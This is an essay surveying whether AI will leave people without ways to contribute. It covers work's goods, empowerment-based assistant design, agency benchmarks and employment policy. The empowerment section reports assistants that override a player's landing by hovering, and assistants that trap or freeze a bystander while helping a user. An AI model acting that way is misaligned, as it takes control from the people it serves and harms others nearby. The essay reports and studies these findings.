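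Some things depend on who does them in a more lasting way. If you promised your dying brother that you would visit his widow every Sunday, a robot could keep her company, but you would still break your promise by not going. Many promises don't require you in particular. If you promised her only that somebody would mend the roof, a robot could do it. A decision can also lose its point when someone else makes it. An adviser may know better than you whom you should marry, but letting the adviser decide means not making the choice yourself. Lederman argues similarly that even if machines find all the new arguments in philosophy, people will still have to weigh them and make up their own minds. He also calls shaping one's own character the one job no machine can take away.

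Being a particular child's parent is the hardest case because it combines a relationship with a great deal of work. Lederman reports Bostrom's argument that loving parents might one day hand over even the raising of their children. On this argument, a robot would be better than the parents at teaching a child to read and would never snap at her, so parents who insisted on doing the work themselves would be putting their own satisfaction first.

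Lederman isn't sure that Bostrom is right, because much of what parents do meets small needs, and the value of helping one another may outweigh the harm of doing it a little worse than a robot would. That seems reasonable for reading a bedtime story, but much less so for caring for a child with meningitis. A child also values having her own father at the school play because he is her father. But this depends on what the child wants, and a child raised by robots from birth might want a robot there instead.

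These cases show that AI could not make everyone redundant in every respect, but people could still lose some of what they have now. Deciding for oneself is a form of agency, but it need not help anyone else. Promises and family ties do involve contribution, but mostly between people who already know each other. Someone with few relatives and friends, who is now useful to hundreds of strangers through a job at the water company, would gain little from such ties.

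### How bad the loss would be

Lederman thinks that if AI did remove most of the work people need done, the loss would be worth accepting. He regards meeting other people's needs as good in itself, so a world without such needs would lack something valuable. But it would also lack hunger and disease, and leave plenty of room for love, travel and art. He finds it narcissistic to mourn the end of other people's suffering because it takes away one's chance to be a hero.

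He compares his dread to what he saw in Val Camonica, the Alpine valley where his wife's parents live. Its villages had their own dialects, with separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts and a name for every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures. Young people now drive up too fast to name anything. The old people grieve over this loss, but he hasn't heard any of them wish to return to the days when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

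The comparison works well for terrible needs but less well for the garden, where nobody suffers if the roses could be slightly better. If the robot takes over, the driver loses his role and the public gains very little. Lederman's own remark about small needs supports this. The more that lives depend on giving a task to a machine, the less anyone should care who gets to do it. But when little depends on doing the task perfectly, even a modest value in human contribution could be enough reason to leave it with people.

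It is also unclear who bears the loss. Scripter, a philosopher at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, is mainly concerned with people who live through the change. He argues, in effect, that it doesn't help to tell a redundant surgeon that choirs and hiking clubs are also meaningful, because she has built her life around surgery for 30 years and has no such history with any hobby. She also lives among people who still admire those with jobs. He accepts that a later generation, who never expected to work, might not miss it. Lederman expects the same of his grandchildren, though he doubts that he himself could adapt.

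### Whether we only think we need to be useful

If people's grandchildren wouldn't miss the wish to be useful, it may be little more than a habit that societies instil when they need workers. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested as much in his 1932 essay *In Praise of Idleness*. He imagined a group of men who make all the pins the world needs in eight hours a day, until someone invents a way to make twice as many in the same time. In a sensible world they would all go home after four hours, but in ours some factories go bankrupt, half the men lose their jobs and the rest still work eight hours. Russell thought people put up with this because they had learned to see work as a virtue, a belief that suited landowners and employers who lived on the work of others.

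Kathi Weeks updated the criticism in *The Problem with Work* (2011). She traces how the reason for hard work changed from religious duty to getting ahead and then to self-fulfilment, while the demand for hard work stayed the same. People who believe that work is the way to fulfil themselves are likely to put up with a bad job. Weeks calls for shorter hours and a basic income, partly to give people time to imagine living differently.

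Danaher goes further, arguing that work is bad for most people most of the time because bosses control them and they have little choice about it. In *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* he even finds something to learn from the *hikikomori*, Japanese people who shut themselves away from society. He doesn't want to make light of what many regard as a serious mental illness, but he thinks withdrawing from the demands of economic life could be a way to flourish. Lederman describes a gentler example, Luo Huazhang, who quit a factory job in Sichuan, cycled to Tibet and took up reading philosophy. In 2021 Luo published a post called "Lying Flat is Justice", which spread quickly among overworked young people in China.

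Other writers make a milder version of the same point. Susskind argues that we find work meaningful because we live in societies that organise everything around it. In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, Chapman (2026) says work is meaningful only for a minority, and many of the others enjoy the company but not the work. He suggests that an improved form of village life could give them the company without the tedium.

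All this is a good reason to distrust people who praise work in general, but a weaker reason to dismiss contribution. People also learn from their culture to love music and to care about strangers, and neither is a mistake. Besides, most of these critics are talking about paid jobs. Danaher defines work as using skills for an economic reward, so by his definition the gardener isn't working. The gardener is doing what Danaher hopes people will do when machines have freed them from jobs, and Danaher expressly says that people can contribute to society in their leisure. But a robot that can do paid gardening can do voluntary gardening too, so the redundancy argument would also apply to the help people gave one another once they were free of jobs.

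### What work supplies

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, Gheaus and Herzog name four goods that people would lose along with their jobs. *Excellence* is developing skill and what comes of it, *social contribution* is doing something useful for society, *community* is working with others as relative equals, and *social recognition* is other people's regard. Jahoda's list of what jobs provide overlaps with theirs, but she was explaining why people stay mentally healthy, while Gheaus and Herzog ask what a just society owes its members.

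A job can provide some of the four without the others. A lonely gravedigger contributes without company or recognition. People in a workshop that makes cheap ornaments may have excellent company but make little of use. Some bankers before the 2008 crash did harm even though they had skill, colleagues and prestige.

Gheaus and Herzog argue that money can't buy these goods and that most people spend so much time at work that they have little chance to find them elsewhere. As long as that is so, they think justice requires that people have a fair chance of finding them at work. They don't claim that only a job can provide these goods, and they accept that much shorter hours or a basic income would weaken the case for supplying them through jobs. So they disagree less than one might expect with Danaher, who thinks people should leave work to find these goods, since their own claim is that people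 who can't leave should be able to find them at work.

A more pessimistic essay in the New Statesman (2019) argues that a society without work would undermine the relationships that make our lives meaningful. The gardener's case suggests this may be too sweeping, since only one of the four goods, social contribution, is in doubt. With the robot in the shed, he still gets better at pruning every year. He has company if other volunteers join him, and recognition if the people at lunch admire the roses.

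How much that matters depends on whether the other three goods are still worth seeking through work without contribution. *Good Work* criticises Gheaus and Herzog for treating contribution as one good among several. It argues that people mostly want the other benefits of work, such as self-realisation, *as part of work* only if they want some of their life to be about the good of others. Someone who doesn't care about that could develop skills more pleasantly at home. If this is right, the robot removes the gardener's reason to look for the other goods in a public garden rather than in his own back yard. The claim seems true of him and of the volunteer who drives patients to hospital, but less true of a mathematician who loves hard problems and would be happy to work on them even if nobody read the answers.

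### People who cannot contribute

If contributing makes a life better, it seems to follow that people who can't contribute have worse lives. Saying this about a man with advanced dementia is uncomfortable, and it could also hurt people who have lost their jobs. Scripter quotes the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who says that these people already come to see themselves as "freeloaders".

Defenders of contribution can answer that something may be good for people without measuring their worth. Saying that friendship is good for people, for example, doesn't insult the lonely, and it gives others a reason to include them. Gheaus and Herzog treat work the same way. They hold that society owes people the opportunity to enjoy the goods of work, so when someone is shut out, they fault the social arrangements rather than the person. They also claim that these goods improve a life only when the person wants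 them, so the claim doesn't apply to someone who is content watching films.

Another answer is that people often misjudge who is contributing. The gardener's friend who uses a wheelchair may be unable to dig but know more about roses than the gardener does. Prestige is also a poor guide to who contributes. In Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice*, the philosopher Michael Sandel says many working people resent that rewards and esteem go to those who manage money instead of those who produce valuable goods. He calls the proper recognition of what people do for society *contributive justice*.

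Neither answer covers everyone. A baby who lives for only a few days never does anything for anyone. Defenders do better to admit that her life lacks the good of contribution, as it lacks friendship and knowledge, and that she matters just as much without it. If they said instead that she contributes by being loved, then so would anybody whose friends are fond of him, and AI could no longer threaten contribution.

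The more practical danger is that an official who believes in the value of contribution will cut off support for people who don't contribute. The belief doesn't require this, since a person can think it good for everyone to have a real chance of being useful and also think that nobody should have to be useful in order to eat. Gheaus and Herzog suggest that if governments find it too difficult to share out the goods of work fairly through jobs, this could be an argument for an unconditional basic income.

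## How AI systems can be designed to leave people in charge of results

The council that bought a robot for its public garden could instead have chosen one that carried water and dug holes but planted only what the retired bus driver told it to. He would still decide how the garden looked, and the people eating lunch might get better flowers too. AI designers have tried to give people this kind of role by choosing which parts of a task to leave to them, training AI to increase people's influence over what happens, and writing rules for how chatbots should treat users' decisions.

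### Dividing the task

*Future of Work with AI Agents* defines a Human Agency Scale with five levels. At H1, the AI does the task alone. At H2, it needs only a little human input to do its best work. At H3, the person and the AI are equal partners. At H4, the AI can't complete the task successfully without human input, and at H5 it can't function without continuous human involvement. A robot that looked after the garden all year would be at H1. One that asked the driver each spring which colours he wanted would be at H2, and one that he had to steer by hand would be at H5.

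Shao and colleagues say that a higher level on the scale is not necessarily better. The scale measures how much the machine depends on people, but not whether their part is worth having. A machine that stopped every ten seconds until someone pressed a button would be at H5, but nobody would feel they had made a garden by pressing it.

Between January and May 2025, the researchers asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about tasks from their own jobs, 844 in total. Workers first talked about what they did and how they saw AI. Then they rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted AI to do each task for them and how much collaboration the task would need. Separately, 52 AI experts judged what AI could do at the time.

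On balance, workers favoured automating 46 per cent of the tasks, even after the survey prompted them to think about job losses and how much they enjoyed the work. In 69 per cent of the responses that were at least moderately favourable, they wanted to free time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, they favoured automating only 17 per cent of tasks. One person in that field wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but added, "No content creation."

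Workers' desire to hand over a task was only weakly correlated (0.17) with AI's ability to do it. Start-ups seem to pay little attention to what workers want. When the researchers matched companies backed by the investor Y Combinator with the tasks, 41 per cent of the matches were with tasks that workers had little desire to automate.

Workers and experts also disagreed about how involved people should be in the work. Workers chose a higher level than the experts on 47.5 per cent of tasks and the same level on 26.9 per cent. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often chose H3. The experts put 16 occupations, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents, mostly at H1.

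Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that workers want more agency, but they asked how much collaboration would be *needed* to do the task effectively. A proofreader who chose H3 may have wanted a say in the work, or she may have doubted that the AI could proofread accurately. Of the 28 per cent of workers who voiced worries in the interviews, 45 per cent doubted that AI was accurate or reliable, and only 16 per cent mentioned its lack of human qualities. If distrust explains most of the gap, the gap will shrink as AI improves.

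The experts' ratings may already be out of date. They named mathematics as one of only two occupations in which most tasks needed constant human involvement, but machines have since made some of their most striking advances in that field. If people have a role only because machines can't do it, they will lose it once machines can, unless there is another reason to keep them in it.

### Reasons to keep a person involved

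In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) collected 18 criteria for deciding how people and AI should share a task. They use *augmentation* more narrowly than Shao and colleagues do, to mean that an AI gives a person information or advice and leaves the decision to her. In *collaboration*, the person and the AI go back and forth, each adapting to what the other has found.

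Whether to automate a task depends partly on the task itself, including whether it involves a decision, how much one case differs from the next and whether it relies on knowledge that experts can't put into words. It also depends on the worker. She should stay involved if the stakes are high, if she will need the skill again, if her later work depends on knowing what happened, or if she finds the task meaningful. Needing to do far more of something, or to do it faster, favours automation.

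The researchers turned the criteria into a points system and tried it on nine scientific tasks. Photographing specimens from a biological collection scored 16, the lowest, and looked suitable for automation. Choosing which conditions to try next when growing protein crystals seemed to suit collaboration. It scored 35 because nobody can reliably predict what will work.

When criteria are scored with points, one consideration can outweigh another, so a simple task that people love could still be scored as one to automate. Many of the criteria rest on older findings that machines perform poorly on complex or unfamiliar cases. The criteria about skill, responsibility and meaning should stay relevant longer, because they don't depend on the machine being bad at the job.

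Irons and colleagues also conclude from earlier research that automation generally causes fewer problems when the machine gathers and analyses information than when it makes the decision. For the tenants' secretary, that would mean letting AI sort the photographs of damp while she decided what to ask the council for. The students who planned their own stories and left the drafting to ChatGPT were still proud of them, which fits this conclusion.

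### A formula for influence

Dividing up tasks one at a time is slow, and an assistant that can do thousands of different things needs a more general aim. One candidate is the person's *empowerment*, which measures how much her actions can influence what happens next. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed it in 2005. It is the largest possible *mutual information* between what a person does and the situation that follows:

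E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

Here s is the present situation, A is what she does and S′ is the situation some steps later. H is *entropy*, or uncertainty, measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The first H on the right is how unsure an observer is about the outcome before he learns what she did, and the second is how unsure he is afterward. The difference is how much the outcome depends on her. "Max" means that we use the mixture of actions that makes this difference largest, whatever she tends to do.

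Suppose the gardener's friend who uses a wheelchair looks after a flower bed with the help of a robot that has four buttons, for roses, lavender, tulips and herbs. If she presses each equally often, the observer faces four equally likely results, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing which button she pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits.

Suppose the robot plants roses whichever button she presses, because most people like roses. Only one result is possible, and log₂ 1 = 0, so she has 0 bits of influence over the bed, even if it looks lovely. A robot that ignored the buttons and planted one of the four flowers at random would also give her 0 bits, because knowing which button she had pressed would not help the observer predict what it planted.

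A more useful robot might also have a switch for planting in the sunny bed or the shady one. Four buttons and two switch positions make eight combinations. If each produces a different result, she has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Without the switch, her four possible actions could give her at most 2 bits, however many results the robot could produce.

### Training assistants to empower people

Empowerment appeals to engineers because the assistant doesn't have to know what the person wants. The usual method is to guess the person's goal and help them towards it, which goes badly if the guess is wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods in a simple simulation where blocks trapped a person in the middle of a grid. An assistant that could move the blocks either guessed which square the person was trying to reach or tried to keep as many outcomes as possible open to them.

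When the guessing assistant had only two squares to consider and one was the goal, the person always reached it, in an average of 2.6 steps. When any square might be the goal, he succeeded only half the time, because the assistant sometimes put a block on the square he was heading for. With the empowering assistant, he always succeeded but took 4.8 steps.

Du and colleagues had 20 people play a computer game in which they landed a spacecraft with an AI copilot that couldn't see the landing site. One version of the copilot earned extra reward for keeping a wide range of final positions within reach, a rough stand-in for empowerment. This version helped players land successfully 33 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent with the ordinary copilot, largely by keeping the craft steady. But when the researchers gave the extra reward too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player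 and hover, which kept every landing site within reach but prevented the player from landing.

Calculating empowerment exactly is too slow for anything much more complicated than a small grid. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses *effective empowerment*, which measures how much a person's actual behaviour affects the future, without searching for the best mixture of actions. The assistant in the paper learned to estimate it from experience.

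The assistant played test games of *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. In a cramped kitchen, it helped its partner score 91, compared with 69 with an assistant that acted at random and 39 with one that tried to infer the cook's aims. In another kitchen, it learned to wait until the cook had put an onion in a pot, then add one itself. The cook was a program that imitated human players, so we don't know whether a person would have liked working with the assistant.

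Oddly, the friend in the wheelchair would score zero on effective empowerment if she always pressed the button for roses. She would get roses every time, but an observer would learn nothing from her choice.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a language model that completes code as a programmer types. Such assistants often write too much and make a choice that the programmer would have made differently. The researchers reasoned that people have little influence while typing what anyone would have typed next, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where a real choice begins.

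To find that point, they took finished programs and cut each one off at a random place. A language model then estimated how likely the next stretch of code was. The longer the stretch, the less likely the model was to predict all of it. The researchers kept the longest stretch for which

−log₂ p(stretch | code so far) < η

and trained the assistant to suggest that much and no more. In their simulations η was 0.32, so the assistant learned from stretches that were at least 80 per cent likely.

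With another language model acting as the programmer, this training raised that model's success rate on contest problems by an average of 192 per cent, compared with an assistant that had only learned to imitate code. Ellis and colleagues also ran a test with 18 real programmers, using a looser threshold, and 78 per cent said they would rather use the empowering assistant than an ordinary one whose suggestions had a fixed maximum length. The empowering assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the ordinary one, and they were roughly half as long. People accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the ordinary assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

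People preferred an assistant that did less, which is encouraging, but they may only have liked the fewer interruptions. The study didn't measure whether the code felt more like their own. Predictability is a poor guide to what people want to hand over. Ellis and colleagues suggest that agents could act automatically whenever the person would predictably have taken the same action. But a grandfather who predictably signs a birthday card every June would not want an assistant to sign it for him.

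### What the formula leaves out

An assistant that only counted options might steer a couple away from having a child because parents can go to fewer places on holiday, even if the couple wanted a child more than anything. Myers and colleagues give this example, and the problem comes from an assumption in their mathematics. They prove that raising effective empowerment raises the minimum a person can expect to achieve on average, but the proof assumes that the goals the person might have are spread evenly over every possible situation. Real people care a great deal about a few outcomes and hardly at all about most others.

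The formula can also give someone as high a score for ordering something done as for doing it. Du and colleagues imagine a man whose way down a corridor is blocked by heavy objects. They want a robot to clear a path so that he can walk, rather than pick him up and carry him. But if the robot carries him wherever he points, his empowerment can be just as high, because he still chooses where he ends up. Someone who picks one of a thousand plots and has an AI write the novel would also score well, though she might be no prouder of it than the students who only approved ChatGPT's stories were of theirs.

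The formula also doesn't measure whether anyone else benefits. The retired neighbour who watches films has plenty of influence over his evenings. An assistant could give everyone that sort of influence and still leave them all living only as consumers. Agency itself also involves more than empowerment. Sharma and colleagues cite Prunkl's distinction between pursuing goals that are truly one's own and having the capacity to pursue goals at all. An assistant could increase someone's capacity to pursue goals while gradually talking her out of her own.

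Helping one person can take influence away from another. An AI that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for a manager makes it harder for her team to meet. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using small grids with a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant that moved boxes to help the user. They calculated the bystander's influence when the assistant moved at random, then subtracted the bystander's influence when the assistant helped the user.

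Assistants that tried to empower the user left the bystander with less influence in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. One pushed boxes towards the square the bystander wanted and then stood on that square. Another left him trapped in a corner because freeing him did not help the user. Assistants that guessed the user's goal were no better. When these assistants could also freeze the bystander for three steps, he lost influence in 96 per cent of layouts.

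One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, this change increased the bystander's influence in 52 per cent and made no clear difference in the rest. But the user achieved significantly less. Somebody has to decide how much each person counts, because the formula can't determine that. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a measure that also accounts for people's goals, their limited reasoning ability and the distribution of power among them.

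In an economy, nearly everyone is affected by AI assistants that other people use. When AI let the tenants' secretary make her own website, it empowered her, as an assistant should, but the local web designer lost a client.

### Rules and tests for chatbots

Developers also publish rules for how their chatbots should behave. OpenAI revised its rules, called the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises them around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

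OpenAI sets the outer limits on its models' behavior, companies that build products on the models direct them within those limits, and users direct them within what the companies allow. An employee who would rather write her own first drafts may therefore find that her company has set up the assistant to write them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version of the Model Spec is similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

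Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, permits people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can simply write it, but if she has said she wants to improve her skills, Claude should help her learn. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while helping her find other sources of support. Claude may voice concern about a user's choice but should respect her right to make decisions about her own life.

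It makes sense to ask what people would endorse on reflection, but a chatbot usually has to guess the answer. Users' ratings don't help much, because people who hand over their judgment to it often like the conversation at the time.

Rules also don't show how models behave in practice. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour, with 500 messages for each kind. One language model wrote the messages and another marked the replies out of ten, taking off points for particular faults. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

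| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Helping a user act on an unusual value instead of steering her towards, say, more money | 42.1 |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false statement that the user hasn't asked about | 39.6 |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user, even if she asks the model to make it | 39.2 |
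| Encourage learning | Guiding a user who wants help without a direct answer | 33.5 |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0 |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for missing information instead of guessing | 24.2 |

No developer did well at everything. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 per cent on leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 17.8 for xAI's. But Anthropic's models scored lowest on respecting unusual values, at 25.1 per cent, while Meta's scored highest, at 56.2. A model that readily pushes back will do well when a user wants it to make important decisions for her, but the same tendency will hurt its score when she has an unusual preference, such as a fondness for palindromes.

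Newer models didn't always do better either. Several of the latest ones asked clarifying questions far more often than most of their predecessors, but scores on social boundaries fell from around 90 per cent for Claude 3.5 models to between 12 and 24 per cent for Claude 4 models. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the scores are less useful as evidence of how today's chatbots behave than as evidence that progress in general ability doesn't guarantee support for agency.

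The test also depends on debatable ideas about agency. A woman who has thought hard about two job offers and asks a chatbot to break the tie may be exercising her agency by delegating, and a refusal could seem patronising. When 468 people marked some of the replies, they often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the agreement between one person's marks and the average of the others' was only 0.32, compared with 0.58 between the language model's marks and the human average. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as a target. Each test is a single exchange, whereas dependence on a chatbot may build up over months.

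### What developers say they want to build

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help them pursue their own goals. He said others in the industry instead planned to automate all valuable work centrally and have people live on a share of the output. Thinking Machines Lab, which the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati launched in February 2025, said it would build systems that collaborate with people instead of concentrating only on fully autonomous ones. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI similarly expressed hope for AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape" rather than AI controlled by a few.

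Mechanize, a start-up launched in April 2025, says it wants to automate all work. It builds simulated work environments where AI systems can practise. Its founders argue that full automation would make people far richer. They also argue that it will happen whatever people prefer, because systems that can replace workers will be more useful than systems that only assist them.

In practice, the two aims may not differ much. A personal assistant that can pursue its owner's goals may also be able to do someone else's job. If everyone has one, people may need less from each other. So a company could keep its promise to empower its users and still leave them with fewer ways to contribute.

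The founders of Mechanize may also be right about the market, because an employer who buys a tool that assists a worker still has to pay the worker. But their prediction is about what will be profitable, and taxes and subsidies could change that.

### When the human part is a formality

If an AI does a task better than a person, keeping the person involved may make the result worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to lose quality when making decisions, and did better when creating something or when the person was better at the task than the AI.

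A careful human reviewer can make an AI's decisions less accurate overall. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong. An official reviews them all, corrects 40 per cent of the mistakes and wrongly overturns 4 per cent of the correct decisions. She fixes 20 mistakes but introduces 38 new ones, so 68 people get the wrong answer instead of 50. If the AI improves until it makes only ten mistakes, the same official fixes four and introduces about 40. She can avoid this by approving every decision, but then her review has no effect on the results.

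An official's part in a decision may also be a formality because she has only 30 seconds for each claim, or because her manager reverses her whenever she disagrees with the machine. Irons and colleagues describe how people become complacent when machines do most of the work, and how someone who takes no part until the AI fails may not understand the situation well enough to take over. They also cite a principle that people should have control over decisions for which others hold them responsible. An official lacks that control if she takes the blame for a machine she can't overrule.

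The idea behind empowerment suggests a way to check whether she has real influence. The department could look at the claims on which she disagreed with the AI and see whether her view prevailed and whether she was right. She has influence only if her objection would change the result, regardless of how often she disagrees or how many forms she signs.

A loss of quality can be worth accepting when it protects against something worse. A hospital might have its doctors read some scans without AI so that they can still notice when the system fails. If the AI checks those scans afterwards, patients lose little except time. A loss of quality can also be worth accepting when, as with the gardener, little depends on perfection or the people who receive the work want a person to do it. None of this applies to the benefit claims, where mistakes can leave people unable to pay the rent and claimants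 presumably care more about getting the right answer than about who gives it.

The people who would be worse off if a task stayed in human hands should have the main say in whether it does. If keeping a task takes only the worker's own time, she can decide for herself. Patients can choose between a doctor and a machine if they know how often each is wrong. Benefit claimants can't take their claims elsewhere, so elected politicians should decide how much human involvement to keep and publish how many extra mistakes result. Workers know best which parts of a job they would miss, so an employer ought to ask them before automating it, but workers shouldn't be able to overrule patients on safety.

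When a business lets its staff keep the tasks they value, the employer usually bears the cost first, and it may lose customers to a cheaper rival that automates everything. It can afford to leave those tasks with staff if customers will pay extra for human work or if its rivals have to follow the same rules, but software designers have little control over either.

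## Policies that would keep people in contributing roles

Governments can change the rules for every employer at once, and they can also hire people or pay them directly. Suppose an AI system takes over a 45-year-old woman's job answering calls for a water company. Her government could replace her income with a monthly cheque. It could give her a role as well as an income by hiring her for unnecessary work, such as counting lamp-posts that a satellite has already counted. Or it could pay her to sit with hospital patients who have no visitors, a role that somebody needs filled. Finding people who need her is much harder than replacing her income, which mostly takes money. Most proposals either leave that search to her or assume that officials will manage it.

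### An income with no duties

A basic income leaves recipients to find a role for themselves. Korinek and Juelfs, who favour it in the long run, argue that generous benefits also help people who stay in work. When fewer people have to take whatever job they can get, employers must offer better pay and conditions.

Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce the share of Alaskans with jobs, and that part-time work became more common. But the dividend is usually one or two thousand dollars, too little to live on, and Alaskans who want a job can look for one in an ordinary labour market.

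The former call handler might do well on a basic income if she already knew people who could use her help, but the money wouldn't help her meet them. Somebody has to set up a hospital visiting scheme, train the volunteers and keep the rota, and payments to individuals don't fund that work. A worse problem would come later if machines took over voluntary work too, because people would have time to help one another but less and less to do. That might not trouble the many workers in Jacobs's survey who would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income, but it would matter to the fifth who refused every offer.

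### A promise of a job

A job guarantee usually pays a fixed wage, and it grows when private employers cut back. India's parliament created a very large one in 2005, promising each rural household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year on projects such as roads, ponds and irrigation channels. World Bank economists later found that many villagers who wanted this work did not get it, especially in poorer states, where the need was greatest.

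The Marienthal trial provided the jobs it promised, and people were better off for having them, but it only had to find work for 62 people. A national scheme might have to find work for millions, with every kind of skill, wherever they live. AI makes this harder because a machine can often do the useful jobs that an official thinks of. The official can then leave the machine unused, as the council did for its gardener, and perhaps give the public a worse service, or use the machine and pay people to do something nobody needs.

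Hospital visiting is safer, since the patients want company. But a job guarantee has to accept everyone who applies, including people who are bad at keeping sick people company, and it can't send them all to hospitals.

### Pointless jobs

David Graeber first argued in a 2013 essay that rich economies were already full of bullshit jobs, which even the people doing them can't justify. A YouGov poll two years later seemed to support him, since 37 per cent of British workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world.

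Other surveys found far fewer. Robert Dur and Max van Lent reported in 2019 that about 8 per cent of workers in 47 countries thought their job was useless to society and another 17 per cent had doubts. Magdalena Soffia, Alex Wood and Brendan Burchell found that about 5 per cent of workers in the European Union in 2015 said they rarely or never felt they were doing useful work. Simon Walo put the figure for American workers at 19 per cent.

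Some of this gap probably comes from the wording. A man who sells shoes may think his work is useful without thinking it makes "a meaningful contribution to the world". When the Collective Intelligence Project asked people in 2026 whether their job made such a contribution, 66.8 per cent said yes. About a third did not, which is close to YouGov's result.

Soffia and colleagues also found that people were more likely to feel useless when their managers treated them badly. A guaranteed job could therefore meet a real need and still feel pointless to the person doing it. If most workers today believe their work is useful, they would lose something by moving to make-work, and many would notice. Graeber favoured a basic income because he trusted people more than managers to decide what was worth doing.

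### Paying for what people already do

The British economist Tony Atkinson suggested a compromise in 1996. Under his *participation income*, the state would pay everyone who took part in society in some approved way. Paid work, looking for work, studying, caring for a child or an elderly relative, and recognised voluntary work would all count. People too ill or disabled to do these things would also receive it. The call handler could qualify by visiting patients, and a son who already looks after his father would qualify by continuing to do so.

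This would give an income to many people who already have a role that somebody needs, and it might improve their standing too. Unemployed Germans became more satisfied when they retired, apparently because nobody expected them to have a job any more. Carers might feel a similar relief if the state officially counted them as contributors.

Eligibility would be hard to check. Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton argued in 2007 that officials would have to judge a huge variety of activities, many of them private. They would have to decide, for example, whether a son qualifies if he spends three afternoons a week with his father, and whether it matters if they mostly watch football. If officials are strict, they will need a lot of paperwork and will turn away people who deserve the money. If they are lenient, the policy will in effect be a basic income with more administration.

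In 2022 Ireland began a narrower scheme, paying €325 a week to 2,000 artists chosen at random from eligible applicants. Applicants had to show a record as artists, but recipients did not have to produce anything in return, which avoided most of the checking. A scheme like this can give people time for a role they have already found, but it can't provide an audience. It would not help the call handler unless she also had a record as an artist.

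### Sharing out the hours

Supporters of a shorter work week hope that employers will hire more people to do the same amount of work. For example, five people working 32 hours a week would replace four working 40, for the same total of 160 hours. This is more attractive than make-work because somebody already wants the work done. Evidence that a few hours of work a week bring most of the mental health benefit also suggests that work could be shared much more widely before each person's share became too small.

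France reduced its standard week from 39 hours to 35 at the start of the 2000s. Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá found no sign that this raised total employment. One reason may be that the amount of work in an economy isn't fixed. Economists call the belief that it is fixed the *lump-of-labour fallacy*. As Korinek and Juelfs explain, the amount of work employers want done depends on what it costs. If workers keep their full salary when their week falls from 40 hours to 32, each hour costs 25 per cent more. An employer already thinking of buying a machine might then buy it.

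The government could make up the lost pay instead, perhaps from taxes on AI companies, so that an hour of work would cost the employer the same. Even then, the remaining jobs might be hard to share. The water company could easily divide a receptionist's week between two people, but two half-time engineers need twice as much training as one full-time engineer. Sharing hours also wouldn't help receptionists if the company no longer needed a human in that job.

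People also differ in whether they want shorter hours. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, respondents in wealthier regions preferred less work to more money, while those in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa heavily favoured more money.

### Tools that need a skilled person

Governments could also try to influence which machines companies build. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call a technology *pro-worker* if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. One of the three tools they imagine for aircraft maintenance would guide a person through every step so closely that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do the job, until a robot took over. Another could also keep planes flying, but it would need a trained mechanic who understands them. It would analyse her photographs and data, recommend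 tests, and generate realistic faults for her to practise on.

Acemoglu and colleagues sort new technologies into five types. Some make workers better at their existing tasks, some make machines better at theirs, and some move tasks from workers to machines. Others let less expert people do what only experts could do before. The fifth type creates new tasks for people, and it is the only one they consider clearly good for workers. Fibre-optic cables and automatic lighting, for example, gave electricians complicated new systems to install and maintain.

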